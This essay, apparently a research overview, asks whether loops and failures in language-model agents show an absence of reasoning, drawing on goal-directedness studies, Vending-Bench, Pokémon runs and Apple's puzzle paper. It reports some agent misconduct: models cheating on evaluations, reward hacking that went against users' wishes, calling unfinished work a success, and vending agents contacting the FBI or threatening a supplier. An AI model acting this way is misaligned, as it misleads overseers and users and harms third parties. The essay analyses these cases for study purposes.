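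A model may have reasoned even if the working it shows is unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in two parallel ways. It estimates that the sum is near 92 and separately works out that the last digit is 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Combining these results gives 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation was wrong, but Claude had still calculated the sum. In the triangle problem, by contrast, the "say 48" feature was active before the model wrote any working, and the calculation that gave 24 didn't control the answer.

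A loop in a chain of thought could therefore begin after the model has settled on an answer, even if no answer has appeared in the text yet. A probe could help distinguish such a loop from a stalled search.

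## Do models keep to a goal over a long task?

Claude's plan for a couplet covers a single line, but an agent that runs a business or plays through a game may take thousands of steps, and many of them will fail. If the agent is goal-directed, it should try something else when a step fails, as Romeo does when he meets the wall. Some agents do this, but others have repeated a useless action for days.

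A model might fail because it lacks an ability or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by measuring goal-directedness.

### Two ways to measure goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what its separate abilities would allow:

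goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Even a model with weak abilities can therefore score 1.

In one test, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but a measurement is typically off by 10% of the block's height. Averaging nine measurements cuts that error to about 3% (10%/√9).

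Suppose the blocks are 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm tall. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. When the model only has to estimate heights, its estimates are good enough to build towers averaging 16.8 cm. But in the real task it measures each block once, and its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then added "for now, I'll proceed". Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to get it to use its full abilities.

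The researchers also considered using the number of measurements as a sign of persistence, but a model that keeps measuring the same block may be stuck in a loop. This sometimes happened with the weaker models, so the researchers reported the median count instead of the mean.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask a different question, which is how well a goal predicts what a system does. Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who thinks the mouse wants the cheese, but isn't perfect at getting it, can give that direction a probability of 0.8. Someone who thinks it has no goal can only give each direction 0.5. The measure compares the average logarithm of the probability that each person gave to what the mouse did:

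- with the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- without the goal: ln 0.5 = −0.69

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. For a longer task, the score is the sum of the differences for all the decisions.

The researchers tried this on simple agents that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. Scores fell towards zero as the agents' moves became more random. They also fell when the target area was larger, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it.

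The result depends heavily on which outcome the researcher picks. If the outcome is the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way can get the maximum score. A model that repeated one sentence forever would count as perfectly directed towards repeating it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. The outcome has to be something outside the text, such as the cheese or a bank balance.

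Neither measure directly tests what an agent does after a failure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes a little closer by changing the agent's surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard and with tasks that required an intermediate goal, but irrelevant things that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

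### The vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It ordered stock by email, set prices, and told a second program when to fill the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The table gives the final value of the business for some of the models.

| | Average | Worst run |
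|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked how fast each product sold and identified weekends as busier. But every model had runs that collapsed, usually starting when the agent tried to fill the machine before an order had arrived. The supplier's email gave the delivery day, and the agent tried that morning, but the goods came later in the day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents treated the failed attempt as a sign that something had gone badly wrong.

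In one run, Sonnet wrote that it was closing the business. When the daily fee was still charged, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. When prompted to continue, it replied, "The business is dead." Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then emailed the supplier every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second.

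o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery and later forgot how to use its tools. It wrote "Advancing the simulation to the next day" without putting the command in the required format, so nothing happened. It failed to use a tool for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, plus any notes they looked up, but this limit does not seem to explain their failures. Backlund and Petersson found almost no link between the day a model's memory filled up and the day it stopped selling (the correlation was 0.167). Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history. The researchers attribute the failures to the agents misreading their situation and then not getting back on track.

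One recovery supports this explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then began writing a story about itself, in which the agent rereads an email and notices from the date that the goods had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine. Correcting its belief about the delivery was enough for the model to try again, and it made some sales.

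### Pokémon

Pokémon games are a longer test. The player explores a world, trains creatures and beats a series of opponents. The model plays through a harness, software that gives it information about the game, carries out its moves and stores its notes.

Anthropic began showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red in early 2025. In one run, according to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, Claude took 78 hours to get out of a cave called Mt. Moon. The average person finishes the whole game in 26 hours. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* describes Claude stuck at another point, where it kept repeating that it had to find a "gatehouse".

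David Hershey, who led the project at Anthropic, explained in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that Claude was bad at reading the screen and would act on a guess for hours. He said earlier versions would have gone on forever. Claude sometimes found a new approach. It once got out of Mt. Moon by letting all its Pokémon faint, which sent it back to a Pokémon Center. It then deleted its notes on the cave because it thought it had made it through.

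Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, using a harness built by an independent developer, Joel Zhang. The first run took 813 hours, and Zhang was still changing the harness during it. The harness did not change during the second run, which took 406.5 hours.

Gemini had false beliefs too. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants tea. Gemini sometimes confused the two versions and spent many hours looking for tea, which isn't in the original. This resembles the seahorse emoji case, where the model kept trying to produce the emoji because it believed the emoji existed.

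Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), offers one explanation, context poisoning, in which the model writes a false statement into its goals or its summary of the game and then reads it back as fact on later turns. *on getting unstuck* (2026) gives a similar account of Claude, which wrote down wild guesses and later relied on them. Google also noticed that Gemini tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. This repetition seems closer to the copying behind verbatim loops than to context poisoning.

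Gemini struggled with mazes where the only route to a nearby target began by leading away from it. But a second copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of these mazes on its first attempt when asked to plan the whole route at once. The model could find the detour but didn't reliably do so while playing.

Gemini also responded to failure by changing its method while keeping the same goal. It got stuck in a spot on a steep road that players leave by pressing buttons faster than the harness allowed. It tried walking, an escape rope and digging, but none of them worked. After four hours, which is slow, it got out with Fly, a move that players normally use to travel between towns. Google points out that nobody can get trapped like this in the ordinary game, so Gemini couldn't have learned the solution from a guide.

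### How current models do

Claude has since finished Pokémon Red, and *a year late claude finally beats pokemon* notes that it had less help in some respects. The harness no longer included hints for understanding the screen or "Critic Claude", a second copy that checked whether the first was getting stuck. But the harness had also changed in other ways, and nobody knows how the older models would do with it.

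Anthropic then reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots. In *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze accepts the result but doubts that better vision is the main reason for it. *The Brave Wanderer*, also by qingze, gives memorised walkthroughs half the credit. Fable 5 had written down the name of an item 141 turns before it appeared in the game. A guide makes it much easier to keep going in the right direction, but the player still has to notice when a move hasn't worked.

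Vending-Bench 2, the successor to the vending machine test, lasts a simulated year. A high final balance would show that an agent can keep a business going for that long, but *AutoVend* (2026) points out that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent might do well because it recovers from its mistakes or because it makes few of them.

Programming gives better evidence that models recover from mistakes. As of late 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Code rarely works the first time, so the agent has to run it, read the error and change something. An agent that usually repeated its failed actions would seldom finish.

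An agent can also fail by settling for its first attempt. This failure and looping could both come from poor judgement of progress, since a model has no reason to write another draft if it can't tell that the first is weak, or to drop a plan if it can't tell that the plan has failed. If so, a model may find it harder to improve a report than a program, because it can run tests on the program but has no such check for whether the report picked out the most important finding.

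A model may stop early for reasons other than poor judgement. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure the blocks again but went ahead without doing so. A developer could test a current model for the same problem by asking it to revise a report. If the second version were much better, the model would have had an ability that it didn't use in the first.

### A goal or a bundle of habits?

Reinforcement learning has made models much better at long tasks, but it has left them with some odd behaviour. METR, which estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score because the model cheated so often. Other models overuse certain phrases or describe unfinished work as a success. Some people think such a model is pursuing a goal, which is to get a high score from whatever is grading it. Others think it has habits that were rewarded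 in training and that it can't easily drop.

Suppose some tests in a coding model's training failed at random. Rerunning a failed test often made it pass, so the model learned to rerun failed tests. A user later gives it a program with a real bug, and it runs the same failing test twenty times.

A model that is pursuing a goal reruns a failed test because it predicts that the test will pass. Once it has evidence that the failure isn't random, it should stop rerunning the test and do something else, such as fixing the bug or, if its only goal is a high score, rewriting the test. If the model is acting from habit, the failure itself triggers another run, and this may happen even after the model has written that another run is pointless.

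| What the agent meets | If it pursues a goal | If it acts from habit |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the action can't work | It tries something else | It may agree, then repeat the action |
| The same cue where the action has no use | It leaves the action out | It does it anyway |
| An obstacle in front of its usual shortcut | It looks for another shortcut | It keeps trying the usual one |

The best evidence that a model has a goal is that some cheating adapts to the situation. When one way of cheating is blocked, a model may look for another, which a fixed habit can't explain. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a more direct test, in which it trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a wide range of real examples of reward hacking. The model then did what it believed would earn a high score on the current task, even when this was harmful or clearly against the user's wishes. But when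 nothing suggested a score or a grader, it seemed to behave well.

The evidence for habits comes mostly from everyday use. A user can tell a model that its stock phrases are annoying, and the model can explain exactly why and then use them again. If it were trying to please the user, it would stop. A defender of the goal view can answer that it is trying to please an imagined grader instead. But a model that treated every request as a graded test would often waste time looking for a hidden answer or guessing at the scoring rules, and most people who use these models for ordinary work don't see this.

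Both views can be partly right. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a model can learn to pursue a high score in situations that look like graded tasks and behave differently elsewhere. Such a model could change its approach after a failure in one setting and repeat itself in another.

The loops described so far have more than one explanation. Haiku's emails and Gemini's search for tea fit a goal combined with a false belief. If the supplier had kept the money, writing to them would have made sense, although a one-second deadline would not. Claude's answer of 48 looks more like a habit, because the model wrote it even though it already correctly believed that the answer was 24.

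o3-mini's 1,300 messages are harder to classify. The model may have believed that it was using the tool correctly, or it may have been copying its earlier messages. The software kept telling it to continue by using its tools, but this didn't explain what was wrong with the format. A researcher could restart the run from that point and explain the mistake. If o3-mini then used the right format, a false belief had probably kept it stuck. If it acknowledged the mistake and wrote the same sentence again, habit or copying would be the better explanation.

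## When does a failure show that an ability is missing?

People drew conclusions from loops long before language models existed. The best-known case is the digger wasp Sphex, which hunts crickets to feed its young. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, inspects the inside, and comes out to pull the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in 1963 that this once happened forty times in a row.

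The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for about thirty years, partly to ask whether people might be sphexish too. In both the story and the argument from loops, behaviour that looked purposeful turns out to repeat itself, so people conclude that there was never any thought behind it.

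### What the wasps actually did

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times. But in another colony, wasps of the same species pulled the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Fabre reported both results and treated the second colony as an exception.

The entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later tried the test on an American species. Their wasp repeated the inspection between four and seven times, depending on the day, and then dragged its prey straight in. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his probable source, the 1931 book *The Science of Life*, describes it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

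The most careful test came in 1985, when the biologist Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

Repeating the inspection can also be useful. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow to grab the prey from the right position, and Brockmann thought that going back in helped stop the prey from getting stuck in the tunnel. In a related species, some wasps repeated the routine up to twenty times. Yet wasps of that species can look after several nests at once, and after a single morning visit to a nest, they can adjust how much food they bring to it for the rest of the day.

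The wasp's loop is real, but it varies between colonies and individuals, and it is a poor guide to what else the wasp can do. This shows that people based a general claim about wasps on the most striking run of one experiment, but not that wasps reason. Loops in language models vary too, depending on the model's size and training, and the transcripts people share are usually the extreme cases.

### Competence and performance

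In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of an English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident but knows the right form. In contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

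A failure can mean that an ability is missing or that something else is getting in its way, and we can tell which by removing the possible obstacles. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies puppet shows in which objects floated in mid-air, the babies stared for longer, as if surprised. They apparently knew more about gravity than their handling of toys had suggested.

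The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability itself.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or choose a suitable task for each. For example, some image-recognition networks label a pattern of meaningless stripes "crossword puzzle", which is less strange given that they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Other differences remained under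 this kind of scrutiny. Nine networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which is trivial for people.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They call it auxiliary oversight when someone assumes that a failure always shows a missing ability. They describe three things that can hide an ability:

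| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| An extra demand in the test | A model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, but picks the wrong one when asked which is better |
| Too little computation | A model fails when it has to answer at once, but succeeds with a chain of thought |
| Interference | A network has learned a general method for addition, but answers that it memorised earlier still get in the way |

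Answer thrashing looks like interference, since Claude's working led to 24 while a memorised response kept producing 48.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a method because people don't use it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two parallel ways of adding 36 and 59 differ from the method taught in school, but they should be judged by whether they work for other sums.

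A defender of language models could explain away any failure by claiming that the ability was there but hidden. That claim is useful only if the defender identifies the obstacle and predicts that the model will succeed without it. For example, researchers found that models could solve letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Critics shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. The original researchers replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting, which models do badly unless they can run code. This explanation can be tested by letting a model run code. If the model still fails, the critics have a stronger case.

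Critics can also apply a double standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to dismiss people's mistakes as slips while counting every mistake a model makes. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other systems against an inflated idea of what people can do.

### People repeat themselves too

The psychologist Jean Piaget described a mistake babies make, called the A-not-B error. An adult hides a toy under cloth A several times, and a baby of about nine months finds it each time. The adult then hides it under cloth B while the baby watches, and the baby often still reaches for A. Some babies look at B while reaching for A, and the mistake is less common when they can reach straight away. Psychologists disagree about the cause, but it can't simply be that the baby never noticed where the toy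 went.

Three-year-olds do something similar when sorting cards. They first sort pictures of, say, red rabbits and blue boats by colour, and then an adult asks them to sort by shape. Many keep sorting by colour, even if they can correctly say where the rabbits go in the shape game. Most five-year-olds can switch. Some adults with frontal lobe damage make the same kind of error on a harder version, in which the rule changes without warning and they have to work out the new one from being told "right" or "wrong".

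Healthy adults have trouble with the Stroop task, in which they have to name the ink color of a word such as "red" printed in blue. They are slower than usual and sometimes say "red", because reading is such a strong habit. William James gave an everyday example of absent-minded people who went upstairs to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another, and ended up in bed.

These cases refute the strong version of the argument from loops, in which a reasoning system would always notice that it was repeating itself and stop. The card-sorting children are especially relevant to the Repotoire transcript because they can know the new rule and still follow the old one, so noticing a mistake and stopping it are separate abilities.

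### Where the comparison fails

The human errors differ from a model's loops in that a healthy adult usually catches a slip within seconds or minutes, whereas a model can repeat a sentence until it reaches its token limit. In humans, persistent repetition occurs mainly in babies, young children and people with brain damage. If models resemble these groups, that suggests they have weak control over their habits.

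There is also less independent evidence about what the model can do. James's absent-minded diner can clearly plan, because people who make such slips plan successfully every day. A model's successes could come partly from memorised text, and how much they do is disputed.

A model's comments on its mistakes are also weaker evidence of understanding than a child's responses. A three-year-old who points to the right box for the rabbits has probably understood the shape rule. A model that writes "stop looping" may just be imitating such remarks, without having detected a loop.

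Similar behaviour can also have different causes. A model in a verbatim loop is mostly copying its earlier text, and nothing suggests that a baby who reaches for cloth A is doing the same. The human cases show only that a reasoning system can get stuck, so they leave open whether a model that gets stuck is reasoning.

### Success can mislead as well

Good behaviour doesn't prove intelligence either, as Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block's target was the idea that a system is intelligent if it would respond sensibly to whatever anyone typed. The counterexample is the machine that looks up its replies, and it works like this:

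1. Programmers write down every possible one-hour conversation in which the second speaker's replies are sensible.
2. A judge types a remark. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and copies out the next line.
3. The judge types something else. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and again copies out the next line.

The machine's replies are as sensible as the programmers could make them, but it only searches a list. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

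*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the fault lies in the machine's use of language, not in its internal processes. If that is right, behaviour could still be enough to identify intelligence. But a judge who sees only a good one-hour conversation couldn't detect this fault.

Nobody could build the full machine. Suppose the judge makes 20 remarks and chooses each from only 1,000 possibilities. The machine would need replies for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different series of remarks, which is about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. A language model has far too few parameters to store that many replies, so it can't literally be Block's machine.

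A language model could answer a famous riddle or a common exercise by recalling the solution instead of reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf similarly argue that a system with a huge table of memorised sums isn't competent at addition, because the table doesn't help with a sum that isn't in it. Success is therefore better evidence of reasoning when the problem is new. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that passing one test doesn't establish an ability and failing one doesn't rule it out.

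### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as proof that reasoning models don't reason. The researchers wanted problems whose difficulty they could increase gradually without changing the rules. They chose four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
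- **Checker Jumping:** swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding or jumping forwards.
- **River Crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves the top n − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

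M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the number of moves. The solution to Checker Jumping grows more slowly, taking (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers of each colour.

| n | Tower of Hanoi | Checker Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 moves | 15 moves |
| 5 | 31 moves | 35 moves |
| 8 | 255 moves | 80 moves |
| 10 | 1,023 moves | 120 moves |

The researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and checked every move with a simulator. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-difficulty puzzles. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero.

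Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same point as without it.

On the hardest puzzles, Claude often fixed on an early wrong solution in its chain of thought and used up the remaining tokens without finding a better one. The collapse in accuracy reflects a failure to complete the task, but not necessarily a loop.

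### The replies and Apple's answers

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Some of the paper's points still need an answer, although The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes.

Lawsen first objected that the models didn't have room to write the longest solutions. At about 10 tokens a move, 12 disks take 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, which is over the 64,000 limit. But most models collapsed before nine disks, and listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models cut their answers short. In someone else's rerun of the test, a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

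In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models didn't just stop. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. They removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also tested DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero to check whether random choices were causing the errors, but it still collapsed at eight disks. At its usual temperature, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles.

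The objection to River Crossing was more serious. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible cases. They dropped those cases from the revised version. They point out that the models were already failing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This suggests that they knew the method but had trouble carrying it out. However, the program is a standard student exercise and appears all over the internet, so the models may have memorised it, which is the kind of case Block warned about.

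Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses programs to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. That is a fair reason to ban tools, but failing without them doesn't necessarily show that the ability is missing. A student who explains the method correctly and then makes a mistake on line 40 of the calculation may still understand calculus.

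Marcus admits that Apple's argument has a weakness, since many people would also make mistakes with eight disks. He replies that this is why people invented computers, and that an AI program solved the puzzle in 1957. His reply is a good argument against trusting a language model with a long calculation. It is a weaker argument that the model can't reason, because it would also apply to people.

### What later tests found

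Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro some of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that answer length couldn't be the problem. Gemini still struggled once there were about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested models with up to eight disks, and none reached the output limit. So the output limit doesn't explain the original collapse.

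Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then had two copies of Gemini take turns. The pair did worse from four disks onward. In most attempts they made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the solution, which is a loop of actions rather than words.

On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four when the researchers used only solvable versions. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three. A large puzzle with a boat for four is easy because the same pattern of crossings can be repeated, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that some puzzles are also harder for models because fewer examples of them appear online. That would fit McCoy and colleagues' results on rare ciphers.

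Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve a collapse of reasoning. They suppose that a model's attention is always slightly off and that these small errors add up over a long task. The model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Because the errors tend to push in the same direction, their typical size grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. In the simplest case, with two possible directions of error, their formula becomes

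accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where r measures how noisy the model is. With an invented value of 0.0001 for r, it gives these results:

| Length of task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 400 | 6% |

Each row's task is twice as long as the one before, and adding a disk to the Tower of Hanoi has roughly the same effect. The model goes from nearly perfect to nearly useless in three doublings, although its method and noise stay the same. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted well but failed completely in one case.

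Random errors at a steady rate don't explain the failures on every puzzle. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave newer models the solution method and asked for one move at a time, with no record of earlier moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and fairly evenly spread. In Checker Jumping, the models got most moves right almost every time but failed on a few specific moves more than half the time. Voting among many attempts didn't fix those moves, because the models kept making the same mistake.

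The models mostly struggled with different moves, so the puzzle doesn't impose a common limit. They also did better on their difficult moves when they had to work out the next eight moves instead of just one. Combining this with voting let o4-mini solve 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which it couldn't solve one move at a time. The model could therefore make moves it had seemed unable to make.

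Newer models still have trouble with long calculations when they work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a different task based on logic circuits. At the greatest depth, Sol got 1 of 100 problems right without tools and Opus got none. When they could run code, they solved most of the problems.

These results support part of Apple's claim. Reasoning models fail at long, exact procedures, even when they have the method and enough space to carry it out. But the failures depend on the puzzle, on how much the model has to do at once, and on whether it has tools. We would not expect this pattern if the models were completely unable to reason, so the puzzles are better evidence that models carry out long procedures unreliably.

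### How much should a loop change someone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure this. Suppose there are two views of a model. On one, it only predicts text and never works towards an answer. On the other, it reasons imperfectly. Someone starts with odds between the two views and then sees a loop. The new odds are

old odds × P(loop if it only predicts) / P(loop if it reasons imperfectly).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. The loop supports one view over the other only to the extent that it is more probable on that view, however strange it looks.

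Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model given a hard set of problems would fall into a loop with probability 0.9 if it only predicts and 0.6 if it reasons imperfectly. A loop is then weak evidence that the model only predicts, because it is just 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, times as likely under that view. Someone who started with even odds should now give that view a probability of 60%.

With the same numbers, the absence of a loop would be stronger evidence. Its probability is 0.1 on the first view and 0.4 on the second, so even odds would become 4 to 1 in favour of reasoning. Anyone who treats loops as evidence against reasoning also has to count the times the model could have looped but didn't.

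The 0.9 is also disputable, because a very good predictor of human text would rarely start a loop. Lowering it to 0.3 would make the ratio 0.5, and the same loop would then count in favour of reasoning. We can't tell from the phrase "only predicts the next token" which number is right.

More loops don't necessarily make a strong case. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of about 58. But ten loops from one model on similar prompts probably share a cause, so those after the first few add very little evidence.

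The way people find loops also affects how strong the evidence is. Suppose a model loops in 0.9% of conversations if it only predicts and 0.6% if it reasons imperfectly. A loop in one randomly chosen conversation is then 1.5 times as likely if the model only predicts. But if people search 1,000 conversations and post any loop they find, the chance that they find at least one is 99.99% if the model only predicts and 99.8% if it reasons imperfectly, so the ratio is barely above 1. A viral transcript is useful for studying what happens in a loop, but its existence is almost no evidence for either view. Fabre's forty repetitions had the same weakness once other writers left out the colony that behaved differently.

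### Observations that would separate the two views

A better test looks for behaviour that one view makes much more probable than the other. Merely deleting the repeated text and letting the model continue wouldn't be enough, because both views allow it to escape once it has nothing left to copy. These tests would be more useful:

| Test | Expected if the model only continues familiar text | Expected if it reasons imperfectly |
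|---|---|---|
| Give it a puzzle with newly invented rules | It fails even on short versions, or follows the rules of a familiar puzzle | It solves short versions and makes more mistakes as they get longer |
| Show it that one obstacle blocks several approaches | It drops the approach that has just failed and tries another blocked one | It drops all the blocked approaches together |
| Change an intermediate result inside the model | It carries on with the usual solution | Its later steps change to fit the new result |
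| Remove the suspected obstacle, such as a long calculation | It improves only where it has seen similar solutions | It also improves on unfamiliar problems |

The second test comes closest to measuring the ability that seems to be missing in a loop. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model would drop all the blocked approaches with probability 0.05 if it only continues familiar text and 0.5 if it reasons imperfectly. If the model drops them all, the evidence favours reasoning by 10 to 1. That would outweigh the loop in the earlier example and leave the "only predicts" view with a probability of about 13%.

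The puzzle in these tests must have new rules, since a model could otherwise recall a solution, and it must be short enough that accumulated errors don't hide the result. It would also help to give people the same puzzle under the same conditions, with no pen and paper if the model has no tools and no chain of thought.

If "only predicts" means that a good enough imitator would pass every one of these tests because people would, then each result is equally probable under both views, and the likelihood ratio is always 1. On that version of "only predicts", neither successes nor failures such as loops are evidence for or against the view.
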